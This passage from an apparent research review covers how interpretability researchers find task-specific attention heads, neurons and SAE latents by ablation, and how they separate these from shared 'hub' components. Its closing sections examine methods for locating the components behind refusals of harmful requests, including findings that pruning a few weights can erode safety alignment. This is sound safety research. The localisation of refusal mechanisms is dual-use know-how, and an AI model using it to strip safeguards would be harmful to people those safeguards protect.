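Kinase chemists also use a simple fraction, the number of kinases a compound hits divided by the number tested. *A theoretical entropy score as a single value to express inhibitor selectivity* calls the cutoff for a hit arbitrary, and mentions a variant that sets the cutoff relative to the compound's strength on its intended target. *Progress towards a public chemogenomic set for protein kinases* notes that scores from panels of different sizes are not directly comparable. Both cautions apply to a statement such as "this head appears in four of six circuits".

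### Ranking components without deleting them

The loss on the target, the difference $d$, and the largest loss on any other task together distinguish all five components in the example, but no single number does.

| Component | Loss on refusal | Difference | Largest other loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 0.7 | 42 | Hub |
| B | 70 | 30 | 41 | Hub that refusal needs most |
| C | 25 | 24 | 2 | Specific to refusal |
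| D | 22 | 15 | 20 | Shared with arithmetic |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 | No clear effect |

A researcher can set a minimum loss on the target, say 10 points, rank the remaining components by $d$, and also report the other two columns. Every component above the minimum stays on the list, so someone who wants to alter refusal with few side effects can choose C, and someone who wants to explain refusal can see that the explanation must include B.

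Wang and colleagues choose compounds in a similar way, looking for ones that bind the target strongly both in absolute terms and relative to other targets. They keep every compound that no other beats on both measures. In their illustration, CEP-701 binds the kinase MEK1 more strongly than any other compound does but also binds several other kinases well, while AZD-6244 binds MEK1 less strongly but binds every other kinase more weakly still. Either can be a reasonable choice, depending on the purpose. In the invented example, B beats every other component on both measures. Without B, the method would keep C but also A, which has the largest remaining effect on refusal, so a network researcher would need a minimum for $d$ as well.

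Several of these biological methods seem not to have been tested in networks. Entropy is an exception, as Tang and colleagues used it in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) to find neurons that fire mainly for particular languages. There is apparently no published test of tau on ablation effects, of the comparison with the nearest competing targets, of choosing components by absolute and relative effect together, or of the permutation test that Wang and colleagues use to judge whether a compound's selectivity for a target could be due to chance. The binomial survivor function from drug screening and the subtraction of a dominant shared signal from CRISPR data also appear untried as filters for hubs. A first trial could use the small transformers in which Bayat Makou and colleagues found separate components for two rules, because a researcher would know in advance which components each score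 should pick out.

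## Checking the result by ablation and finding out what the hubs do

A filtered list amounts to a prediction that removing its components will harm the target task and little else. The scores behind it may come from gradients or from removing components one at a time, so the researcher still has to remove the whole list at once and see what happens. A full check involves four ablations:

1. The filtered list, tested on the target and every task in the panel, with examples that played no part in choosing the components.
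2. Random sets matched to the list in type and layer.
3. The hubs that the filter took out, to see how much of the target's performance depends on them.
4. The filtered list again, tested on a second dataset that demands the same ability in another form.

The random sets have to come from the same model, because models differ greatly in how much their performance drops when any components are removed. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), removing random heads lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points in Llama 2 13B and by almost 30 points in Gemma 2B. Testing on the second dataset helps identify components that handle the wording or layout of the first dataset rather than the task.

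### Removing heads in random sets

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did much of this check on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for the attention heads responsible for mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 evaluations. Choosing five heads greedily, with a new round of tests after each choice, takes 5,120.

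Their method needs far fewer because it removes many heads at a time and works out afterwards which were responsible for the damage. Suppose a model scores 80% intact, 79% without heads A and B, 41% without A and C, and 40% without B and C. Head C must account for nearly all of the loss, although no run removed it alone. With hundreds of heads, a regression does this reasoning:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1$$

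Here $y$ lists the model's accuracy in each of $M$ runs, and $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy of the intact model. The table $\Phi$ has a 1 wherever a run removed a head and a 0 elsewhere, and $x$ lists the effect of removing each head. The last term penalises non-zero effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the assumption that only a few heads matter. The heads with the most negative effects matter most for the task.

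For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs, each of which zeroed about 20 heads and tested the model on 100 word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each head was therefore zeroed in only about two runs, so the resulting list is noisy. On average, it contained only a third of the top five heads from the one-at-a-time test, or about half with 300 runs. But most of the effect comes from two heads, and removing just those two lowers the score by 35 points. Earlier research on arithmetic had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

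The table shows how many accuracy points the Llama models lose without the five heads chosen on one dataset. Arithmetic is a set of plain sums, and MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests. The last column averages four general benchmarks.

| Model | Heads chosen on | Loss there | Second dataset | Loss there | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 40.6 | Arithmetic | 60.2 | 1.0 |
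| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 67.2 | GSM8K | 37.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 40.8 | Arithmetic | 53.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 22.8 | Arithmetic | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 11.7 | HumanEval | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 10.4 | HumanEval | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MBPP | 6.9 | HumanEval | 2.0 | 1.2 |

In the largest of these models, the mathematics heads clearly pass the check. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only 6 points and did not lower the Arithmetic score. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points, so the drop is not mainly caused by the use of zeros.

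The fourth row shows why the second dataset is useful. In Llama-3.2-1B, the five heads chosen on GSM8K have almost no effect on plain sums, and the method found five entirely different heads with Arithmetic. The GSM8K heads may help the model read a word problem or write out its solution, but they do not seem to do the calculation. They would have looked like mathematics heads if they had been tested only on GSM8K and the general tests.

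The model chooses between given answers in the four general benchmarks but writes its own in GSM8K and the programming tests. A head needed for any long answer could therefore look specific to mathematics or code. This is unlikely for the mathematics heads in the two larger models, because the software also scores Arithmetic as a choice between given answers. There is no such control for the code heads, but measuring their effect on GSM8K would provide one. The result for swearing is less certain. Removing five heads made Llama-3.1-8B produce 80% fewer swear words, but the test had only 12 prompts, six of which the experimenters had used to choose the heads.

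### Universal heads

Some heads appeared regardless of the task. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the task-specific lists before running the tests above, so the specificity in the table is partly due to this filtering. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after removing each universal head alone. L1H29 means head 29 in layer 1, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

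| Model | Head | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L0H22 | −27.3 | −18.0 | +1.0 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L0H23 | −4.1 | −19.2 | −9.8 | −14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
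| Llama-3.2-1B | L0H29 | −10.2 | −24.2 | +7.5 | −9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | L0H31 | −16.4 | −22.5 | −16.4 | −4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | L1H29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | L1H31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Without L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B often repeats one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K and prints a string of backticks on HumanEval. On MBPP, it writes a function that checks whether a number is prime, whatever program the prompt requests. Reading a sample of outputs after every ablation is useful because an accuracy of zero doesn't show whether the model gets its sums wrong or can no longer write a sentence.

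All twelve heads are in the first two layers. This fits *First Attentions Last* (2025), where removing the first attention layer from three Llama-family models raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, far more than removing a later one. But not every head in an early layer is a hub. L0H29, the head that matters most for rhyming in Llama-3.1-8B, is also in the first layer, and removing it lowers performance by 18.6 points on rhyming but only 0.2 on the general tests.

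The word "universal" is also too strong. Removing L1H31 from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its score by 77 points on GSM8K and 48 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, but by only 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing any one of that model's three universal heads changes its rhyming score by no more than a point. In Qwen-2.5-14B, removing L0H27 harms general performance less than removing the five heads chosen as specific to code, which lowers it by 2.2 points. Only the effect on mathematics shows that L0H27 is not a code head.

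### Heads for multiple-choice questions

Bair and colleagues also looked for heads responsible for hazardous knowledge, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head, L0H14, lowered scores on the three subjects by 41, 20 and 15 points, to about the level of guessing. The head does not appear to be specific to hazardous knowledge, because removing it also lowered the score by 37 points on MMLU, which has the same format but mostly harmless questions. The GSM8K score fell by only 1.3 points. L0H16 in the same model and L0H22 in Llama-3.2-1B behaved similarly.

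Bair and colleagues call these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads, but removing them barely changed the score on ARC Challenge, which is a multiple-choice test of scientific knowledge. This may be because the standard testing software has the model name a letter on MMLU and WMDP but compares the probabilities of the full answers on ARC. If so, the heads help the model connect an answer to its letter. L1H31 in Llama-3.1-8B shows the reverse pattern, since removing it lowers the ARC score by 33 points and doesn't change the MMLU or WMDP scores. Scoring the same ARC questions both ways would test this explanation.

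In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found no head of this kind and only weak effects on WMDP. Bair and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely on shared mechanisms for the format and that separate mechanisms for each kind of knowledge may emerge only at larger scales, but three Llama models are not much evidence for a trend.

### Why tests of whole circuits found less specificity

Li and Subramani also studied Llama-3.2-3B, and found a specificity gap of about zero for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. In the same model, Bair and colleagues found that removing five heads lowered the GSM8K score by 41 points and scores on other tasks by about one. The two studies differ in almost every design choice.

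| | Bair and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Attention heads | Heads and whole MLP blocks |
| Size of the set | 5 of 672 | About 55 to 62 of 700 |
| Score | Accuracy after removing heads | Gradient estimate from paired prompts |
| Hubs | Taken out before testing | Left in |
| Comparison | The same heads on other tasks | Other tasks' circuits on the same task |

No experiment seems to have separated these differences, so we can only infer how much each one contributes. The MLP blocks are probably the main cause. Li and Subramani report that every example's circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. A model without MLP blocks can presumably do very little, so it hardly matters which heads the experimenter removes with them.

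A smaller circuit doesn't solve this problem. When Li and Subramani kept only the top seven components for addition, about six were MLP blocks and one was a head. Any mathematics heads of the kind Bair and colleagues found would mostly be missing from that set.

Removing hubs first also matters. It made the neuron lists of Onami and colleagues much more specific, but Li and Subramani did not filter their circuits this way.

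The scoring methods also pick out different hubs. The three heads common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B are in layers 4, 9 and 15, while the universal heads are in layers 0 and 1. The common heads come from the base model and the universal heads from its instruction-tuned version, which might account for some of the difference. Comparing paired prompts cancels whatever a head does on both, but zeroing the head does not, so a head that makes the same contribution to every text would look important only with Bair and colleagues' zeroing method.

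The two studies largely agree on arithmetic, since Li and Subramani also found components dedicated to addition. In all their other tasks, removing the components that appear in only one task's circuit either harmed other tasks at least as much or did little harm at all. Arithmetic may be more localised than most abilities, and if so, a study that features it will tend to find task-specific heads. The clearest way to settle the question would be to score only heads with both methods, take the top five from each and test both sets on the same panel of tasks.

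### Attention sinks

Of the hubs that the filter lists, attention sinks are the easiest to recognise. A head's attention must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant, and the surplus can go to the marker at the start of the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scores each head by the average share of its attention that the first token receives.

A head with a high sink score is not necessarily a hub. Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from three models and found that removing those with high scores hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, especially in the deeper layers. Sinks are also too common for most to be hubs. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reported that the share of sinks was 46% for Llama 3.1 8B and 78% for the 405B version.

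Early layers can be an exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sok and colleagues found that removing heads with high sink scores near the start of the network sometimes lowered accuracy. One of the universal heads in that model, L0H31, also attends overwhelmingly to the first token, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later heads do the same. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks appear only after a particular layer greatly enlarges the first token's activations and makes them almost identical for every input. If that account is right, many later heads depend on the components that produce this state, which could make those components hubs even if each later sink is dispensable.

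Heads that can be removed individually with little effect may still matter as a group. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, starting with the strongest sinks, its average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 67% to 63%. But its MMLU score fell from 65% to 52%, and its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Before dismissing a group of sinks as irrelevant, a researcher should therefore remove the whole group and check each task separately.

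### Dense SAE latents and output machinery

Most SAE latents rarely fire, but some fire on a large share of tokens. Researchers often suspected that these dense latents were training artifacts, and some added penalties to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

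Researchers deleted the directions that the dense latents represent from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents as before. If dense latents were a by-product of training, they should have appeared in both cases. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that represent opposite ends of the same direction.

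Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents by function. Their criteria could serve as a first set of tests for any hub whose activations a researcher can record.

| Kind | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Position | Activation tracks the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Active over long stretches, for a topic that differs from text to text |
| Confidence | Has little direct effect on any particular token, but removing it changes how evenly the model spreads its probabilities |
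| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses begin with the same letter |
| Meaningful word | Fires mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs |
| Principal component | Lies along the direction in which activations vary most |

Position latents are most common in early layers and alphabet latents in the last one, where they make up a fifth of the dense latents. Alphabet latents are general output components, since they help choose the next token whatever the text is about. Confidence latents are also general, and seem to work through the step that rescales the residual stream. When the experimenters froze that step, removing a pair of these latents had much less effect. Rescaling should scale all the logits together without changing their order. A component of this kind could therefore look like a hub when the score is a difference in logits but not when it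 is accuracy, so comparing the two measures is an easy way to find one.

The context-binding latents are harder to interpret. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with them, an AI judge could usually match the new text to the topic the latent had represented in that context. The judge found 53% to 80% of cases unclear when given examples from other contexts, compared with 2% to 5% when the examples came from the same context. A researcher who reads only the top activations of such a latent across many texts might dismiss it as noise.

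Dense latents and hubs are different categories. A position latent can fire on every token of an addition problem without affecting the answer, and a latent that rarely fires can be essential when it does. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are mixtures of several rarer features, so a hub that matches none of these descriptions may still have a function.

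### Backup components

Two heads that do the same job can both get low scores, because the damage appears only when both are removed. The regression of Bair and colleagues can miss such a pair, since it assumes that the effects of removing heads add up. It could detect the pair only if some run removed both heads. With about 20 of 1,024 heads removed in each of 100 runs, the chance of that is about 4%. Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates how heads interact, and removing the five heads it found did about the same damage on GSM8K. However, they ran ProxySPEX on only three of the model's 32 layers, so both methods could have missed backup heads in the other layers.

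Removing larger random sets of heads removes more pairs together. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied networks that process video, removing a random quarter of the 384 heads in each of 3,000 trials, so any two heads were missing together in about 190 trials. They measured each head's importance as the average loss over the trials without it. This ranking still missed some joint effects. In one model, removing the heads that attend to nearby parts of the video did more harm than removing the same number of top-ranked heads.

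*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Its method splits a network's weights into small parts. A part counts as unnecessary for an input only if the experimenter can weaken or remove it, in any combination with the other unnecessary parts, without breaking the output. No one can try every combination, so during training the method searches for the most damaging ones. Two parts that back each other up could not both count as unnecessary, because removing both would break the output. For an ordinary list of heads, a researcher can approximate this test by removing low-scoring heads in groups, especially groups with similar attention patterns.

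### Zeros outside the normal range

The opposite error is to overrate a component because zero is an abnormal value for it. One would expect garbled text in that case, but also if the head were essential.

Bair and colleagues published a comparison with average outputs for the five mathematics heads, but not for the universal heads, where the comparison matters more. If the model stayed fluent when L1H29's output was replaced with its average, the head's main contribution would be a constant, and no task would depend on what it computes from the text. If the model still printed backticks, the head would be carrying information that most tasks need. Another useful test is to copy in the head's output from an unrelated prompt, since the head really produces that value.

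### Floor effects and partial ablation

If removing a hub reduces the model's score on every task to zero or to chance, the differences between the drops reflect only how well the model did on each task before the removal.

Subtracting the average loss on general tests from the loss on the target task can fail to distinguish a universal head from a set of task-specific ones. Removing L1H29 lowers accuracy by 77.3 points on GSM8K and by an average of 37.9 on the general tests, a difference of 39.4. Removing the five mathematics heads gives almost the same difference, 39.6. Dividing each loss by the accuracy above chance separates the two cases. Removing L1H29 eliminates 98% of that accuracy on GSM8K and about 94% on the general tests, while removing the mathematics heads eliminates 52% and 2.5%.

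In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed heads from the circuit that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters uses for trivia questions. The model's scores on all four mathematics and science tests fell to zero, from as high as 66%. The same kind of ablation in a model with 7 billion parameters lowered no score by more than 2.4 points. The smaller model therefore needs something in that set of heads, but because all four scores fell to zero, we can't tell which test needs it most.

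Accuracy can also hit a floor in tests that keep only part of a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one word-frequency band gave 0% accuracy by themselves in every model. This result shows only that the connections cannot work alone, since they help a great deal when the shared core is present.

Dividing by the available accuracy helps to identify a hub but cannot rank the tasks that depend on it, because all of them have lost nearly everything. For that, the researcher has to weaken the hub without removing it, much as partial knockdown of a gene does. If $a$ is the component's output and $\bar{a}$ its average, the experimenter replaces $a$ with

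$$a_\alpha = \bar{a} + \alpha\,(a - \bar{a})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves the component unchanged, and setting it to 0 replaces its output with the average. Moving the output towards the average instead of towards zero keeps the values closer to their normal range. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for one hub and three tasks. Guessing gets 50% on verb agreement and 0% on the other two.

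| $\alpha$ | Addition | Translation | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 91 | 94 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 62 | 78 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

Fully ablating the hub removes at least 99% of the accuracy above chance on all three tasks, so it doesn't show which task depends on the hub most. At half strength, addition loses 40%, while translation loses 3% and verb agreement 4%. All three tasks therefore depend on the hub, but addition depends on it most. Testing at a single setting could have missed this, since the differences are small at 0.75.

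Addition might also be a fragile task that gets worse before others under any disturbance. Weakening a second hub in the same way can test this. If running that hub at half strength leaves addition at 90% but lowers translation to 60%, addition is not especially fragile, and its reliance on the first hub is real. If addition again falls first, the results in the table reflect addition's fragility more than the first hub's role.

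Park and colleagues ran a similar test on heads that had become active early in a model's training on mathematics problems. Halving these heads' outputs in the original model lowered its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised its scores on two other mathematics tests, from 56% to 63% and from 38.5% to 42.1%. The heads may therefore help with one kind of problem and hurt performance on others. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to three answers and would need to be confirmed on a larger set of hard problems.

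## What filtering does to the search for safety mechanisms

Safety researchers look for the parts of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests, so that they can explain refusals and keep later training from eroding them. A plain attribution score doesn't isolate these parts, because refusing also depends on the parts that let the model read and write. Researchers therefore often score every part on both harmful and ordinary requests, then remove those that score high on ordinary ones. They call the removed parts utility components, because they support the model's general usefulness.

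### Why the subtraction can remove part of the mechanism

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied this filter to individual weights. They used a safety dataset of harmful requests paired with refusals, and a utility dataset of ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. On each dataset, they estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the model's loss. They then selected the weights that ranked highest for safety, except those that also ranked highest for utility.

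Wei and colleagues had a good reason to subtract the weights that matter for general ability from those that matter for safety. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the weights with the highest safety scores were also essential for general ability, and removing them lowered average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. The top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for utility overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers.

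But their own example shows that the filter can remove components the model needs in order to refuse. To refuse a request for five steps to commit a fraud, the model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and write a suitable refusal. Ordinary requests also require the model to understand instructions and write sentences, and a question about consumer law requires it to know what fraud is. Subtraction leaves only what refusals need and ordinary requests do not. Wei and colleagues were looking for that remainder, but it may be a small part of what the model uses to refuse. Subtraction would remove a component such as B in the invented refusal example, which matters for every task but most for refusal.

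The choice of ordinary requests determines which components are subtracted. Wei and colleagues searched their ordinary instructions for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related examples. This keeps refusals out of the utility set, but it probably also removes many harmless questions about dangerous subjects. A component that only recognises the subject of fraud could then remain after the subtraction and look specific to safety. Adding questions such as "How do banks detect fraud?" would help separate components that recognise a subject from those that respond to harmful intent. Subtraction can also remove too much. If researchers used lying as the comparison for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they would subtract any attention heads that the two share.

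Filtering can remove nearly all the candidate neurons. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored rows and columns of the attention matrices, which they call neurons, by how much removing them changes the model's output. They listed the top 3% in each layer for harmful prompts and for ordinary ones, in three models and seven languages. Between 91% and 95% of the neurons on the ordinary list were also on the harmful list. Since the lists are equally long, removing the shared neurons cuts the harmful list by the same percentage and leaves less than 0.3% of all the neurons scored.

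Zhang and colleagues take the high overlap as confirmation that subtraction filters out general language processing. It could equally mean that the model refuses requests almost entirely with components it uses for everything. Some of the remaining neurons may also be noise from near the cutoff, as with any set difference, but not all of them are, since Zhang and colleagues found that these neurons affect refusals far more than randomly chosen ones do.

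### Four methods and ten datasets

If a model has a definite set of components for safety, different collections of harmful requests should lead researchers to the same components. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tests this for four published methods, each of which identifies a "safety region" made of a different kind of unit.

| Method | Units | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
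| SNIP and Wanda | Single weights | The top few percent by estimated effect on the loss (SNIP) or on a layer's output (Wanda) |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of weight matrices | Those with the largest effect on the model's internal representation, consistently across harmful requests |
| NLSR | Weights of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on trained while the model itself stays fixed | The largest 20% after safety training and compression |
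| SafeLayer | Whole layers | A block of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model |

For SNIP and Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR, the experimenters used the dataset from the original study and drew nine more of the same size from a public collection of harmful requests. The datasets had 128, 200 or 2,000 examples, depending on the method. The experimenters identified a region $R_i$ with each dataset and calculated the overlap of all ten at once:

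$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R_0 \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_9|}{|R_0 \cup R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_9|}$$

This intersection over union (IoU) extends Jaccard overlap from two sets to ten. The experimenters then used each method to find a utility region from ordinary instructions, subtracted it from all ten safety regions and recalculated the overlap.

| Method and model | Overlap before subtraction | Overlap after |
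|---|---|---|
| SNIP, four models | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, four models | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| SafeNeuron, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SafeNeuron, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |

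The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover different cutoffs as well as different models. Subtracting a small share of the weights, those ranked highest for utility, produces most of the drop in overlap. With SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top 1% of weights for safety overlapped by 0.29. Subtracting the top 1% for utility reduced this to 0.20, and subtracting the top 9% reduced it to 0.17.

The experimenters conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. They interpret the drop after subtraction as a sign that safety and utility are entangled, and suggest that safety may depend on distributed components that vary with the input. But they allow that a region with blurred edges might exist, or that better methods might find one. They present their results as a test of the methods' consistency, and do not deny that the methods have worked in particular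 settings.

The overlap of all ten regions is a strict measure, because a component drops out of the intersection if even one dataset misses it. If a model had a fixed set of safety components and each dataset independently revealed 95% of them, any two regions would overlap by about 0.90, but all ten would overlap by only about 0.60. An overlap of 0.62 is therefore consistent with a fairly stable region, and it is not comparable with the overlaps between pairs of circuits that Li and Subramani reported.

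The ten datasets also have limited variety, because nine come from the same collection. With SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the overlap after subtraction seemed to settle as the experimenters added these nine to the original dataset, and the last one lowered it by only 3.3%. When they started with the nine instead, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. A region can therefore look stable as datasets from one collection are added, yet still shrink when a dataset from another source is included.

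The experimenters also built datasets that each cover one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to produce regions that overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Subtracting the utility region hardly changed this. For Wanda in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the cutoffs at 1%, the correlation went from 0.75 to 0.77. These correlations rest on only ten pairs of datasets, and some of those for SNIP are not statistically significant. Still, they suggest that some of the weights left in a "safety" region help the model process a particular subject. Subtracting a utility region found with ordinary instructions that never mention the subject would not remove such weights. For SafeNeuron the correlations were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

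### The method the experimenters could not reproduce

SafeLayer has no overlap figures because the experimenters could not reproduce its second stage. The first stage compares the model's internal representations of pairs of requests, layer by layer. In the early layers, a harmful and an ordinary request look about as similar as two ordinary ones, but in the middle layers the two similarities diverge. The experimenters reproduced this pattern in four models and got much the same result with nine new sets of harmful requests.

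The second stage looks for the block's exact boundaries by changing the strength of a candidate block of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The code for judging refusals was not available, so the experimenters tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. The GPT-4 judge agreed closely with a human rater on 100 questions per model, but neither approach reproduced the published results for Llama 2, Llama 3 or Phi 3. With two other sets of such questions, the refusal counts for Llama 2 peaked at several different layers, whereas the method assumes a single block.

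The first stage gave consistent evidence that models begin to distinguish harmful requests in their middle layers. But the experimenters could not confirm where the responsible block ends, or that there is a single block at all, which is a different failure from a low overlap.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Removing shared components lowers the overlap between two regions, even though every remaining component stays in the same regions. Suppose each region has 100 components and they share 77. Together they contain 123 distinct components, so their overlap is 77/123, or 0.63. If 50 of the shared components are utility components, removing them leaves 27 shared out of 73, an overlap of 0.37.

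The argument also holds for ten regions, because the experimenters subtracted the same utility region from each. Let $I$ be the number of components in all ten regions and $U$ the number in at least one. If subtraction removes $r$ components from the common core and $s$ from the rest, then

$$\text{overlap after subtraction} = \frac{I - r}{U - r - s}$$

Filtering lowers the overlap whenever utility components make up a larger share of the core than of the union. They probably do, since a component that every request needs should turn up with every dataset. The table gives an invented breakdown that would produce the published fall from 0.62 to 0.16.

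| Components | Found with all ten datasets | Found with only some | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility components | 56 | 6 | 0.90 |
| All others | 6 | 32 | 0.16 |
| Whole region | 62 | 38 | 0.62 |

In this example, the other components have an overlap of 0.16 both before and after the subtraction, and the average falls only because the utility components had raised it. The fall therefore supports the claim that the stable part of a safety region consists largely of general components. It does not show that subtraction made anything less stable, and it is not separate evidence against a safety region, so the result to explain is the overlap of 0.16 rather than the fall.

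The overlap of 0.16 might be low because the components that serve only safety really do change with the dataset, or because many of them score so close to the cutoff that noise determines which datasets reveal them. Comparing the filter with random removal would not settle this. Removing 50 of the 123 components at random would leave about 46 shared out of 73, an overlap of 0.63, so almost any real filter would seem to reduce the overlap sharply by comparison.

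A better baseline would match each component that survives the subtraction with a utility component that has a similar safety score. The experimenter would then compare how many of the ten datasets each one appears with. If the two groups recur equally often, the low overlap mostly reflects scores near the cutoff. If the surviving components recur less often, scores near the cutoff don't fully explain the instability. The experimenter could also run the whole procedure on another ability, such as translation, with ten datasets and the same utility region. Equally low overlap there would show that the problem is not specific to safety. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* includes neither comparison.

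Even an overlap of 0.16 is far above chance. Picking a quarter of a model's components at random for each of ten datasets would give an overlap of about one in a million. Some components outside the utility region therefore recur with every dataset. They are good candidates for closer study, although they may respond to something else the harmful requests share, such as their style.

### Safety neurons

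Other researchers have found more stable sets of components by comparing two conditions instead of subtracting one list from another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared a model trained to follow instructions with a version trained further to avoid harmful answers. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the two. This filters out processing that both versions share, including much of their general language processing. The method therefore finds what safety training changed, but it could miss components that refusals also need and that were already present before that training.

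Chen and colleagues then ran the less safe version while copying in the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the safer one. These were 3% to 6% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and copying them recovered over 90% of the safer version's performance on a safety measure. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. This is consistent with the low overlaps between safety regions, because they varied the seed but not the collection of harmful requests.

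They also trained models for other goals, including helpfulness and reasoning. The ranking of neurons for safety resembled the ranking for helpfulness much more than the ranking for reasoning, and about 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. Subtraction would therefore remove about three quarters of the 20,000 safety neurons if utility were measured by helpfulness, but should remove far fewer if it were measured by reasoning.

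When Chen and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into a helpfulness-trained one, the second model's answers became safer and less helpful, so these neurons had a causal role in both behaviours. The two kinds of training require different activations from the same neurons. A set difference would not show this, because it depends only on whether a neuron is on each list.

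More recent studies also suggest that some safety-related neurons are separable from general ability. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) identifies 48 to 130 safety neurons for text in each of ten models, and reports that general ability hardly depends on them. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) adds a matched control. The model scored 69.2 on a multilingual mathematics test both without its safety neurons and without random neurons from the same layers. These results show that the selected neurons are not hubs, but a refusal may also need components that the selection left out.

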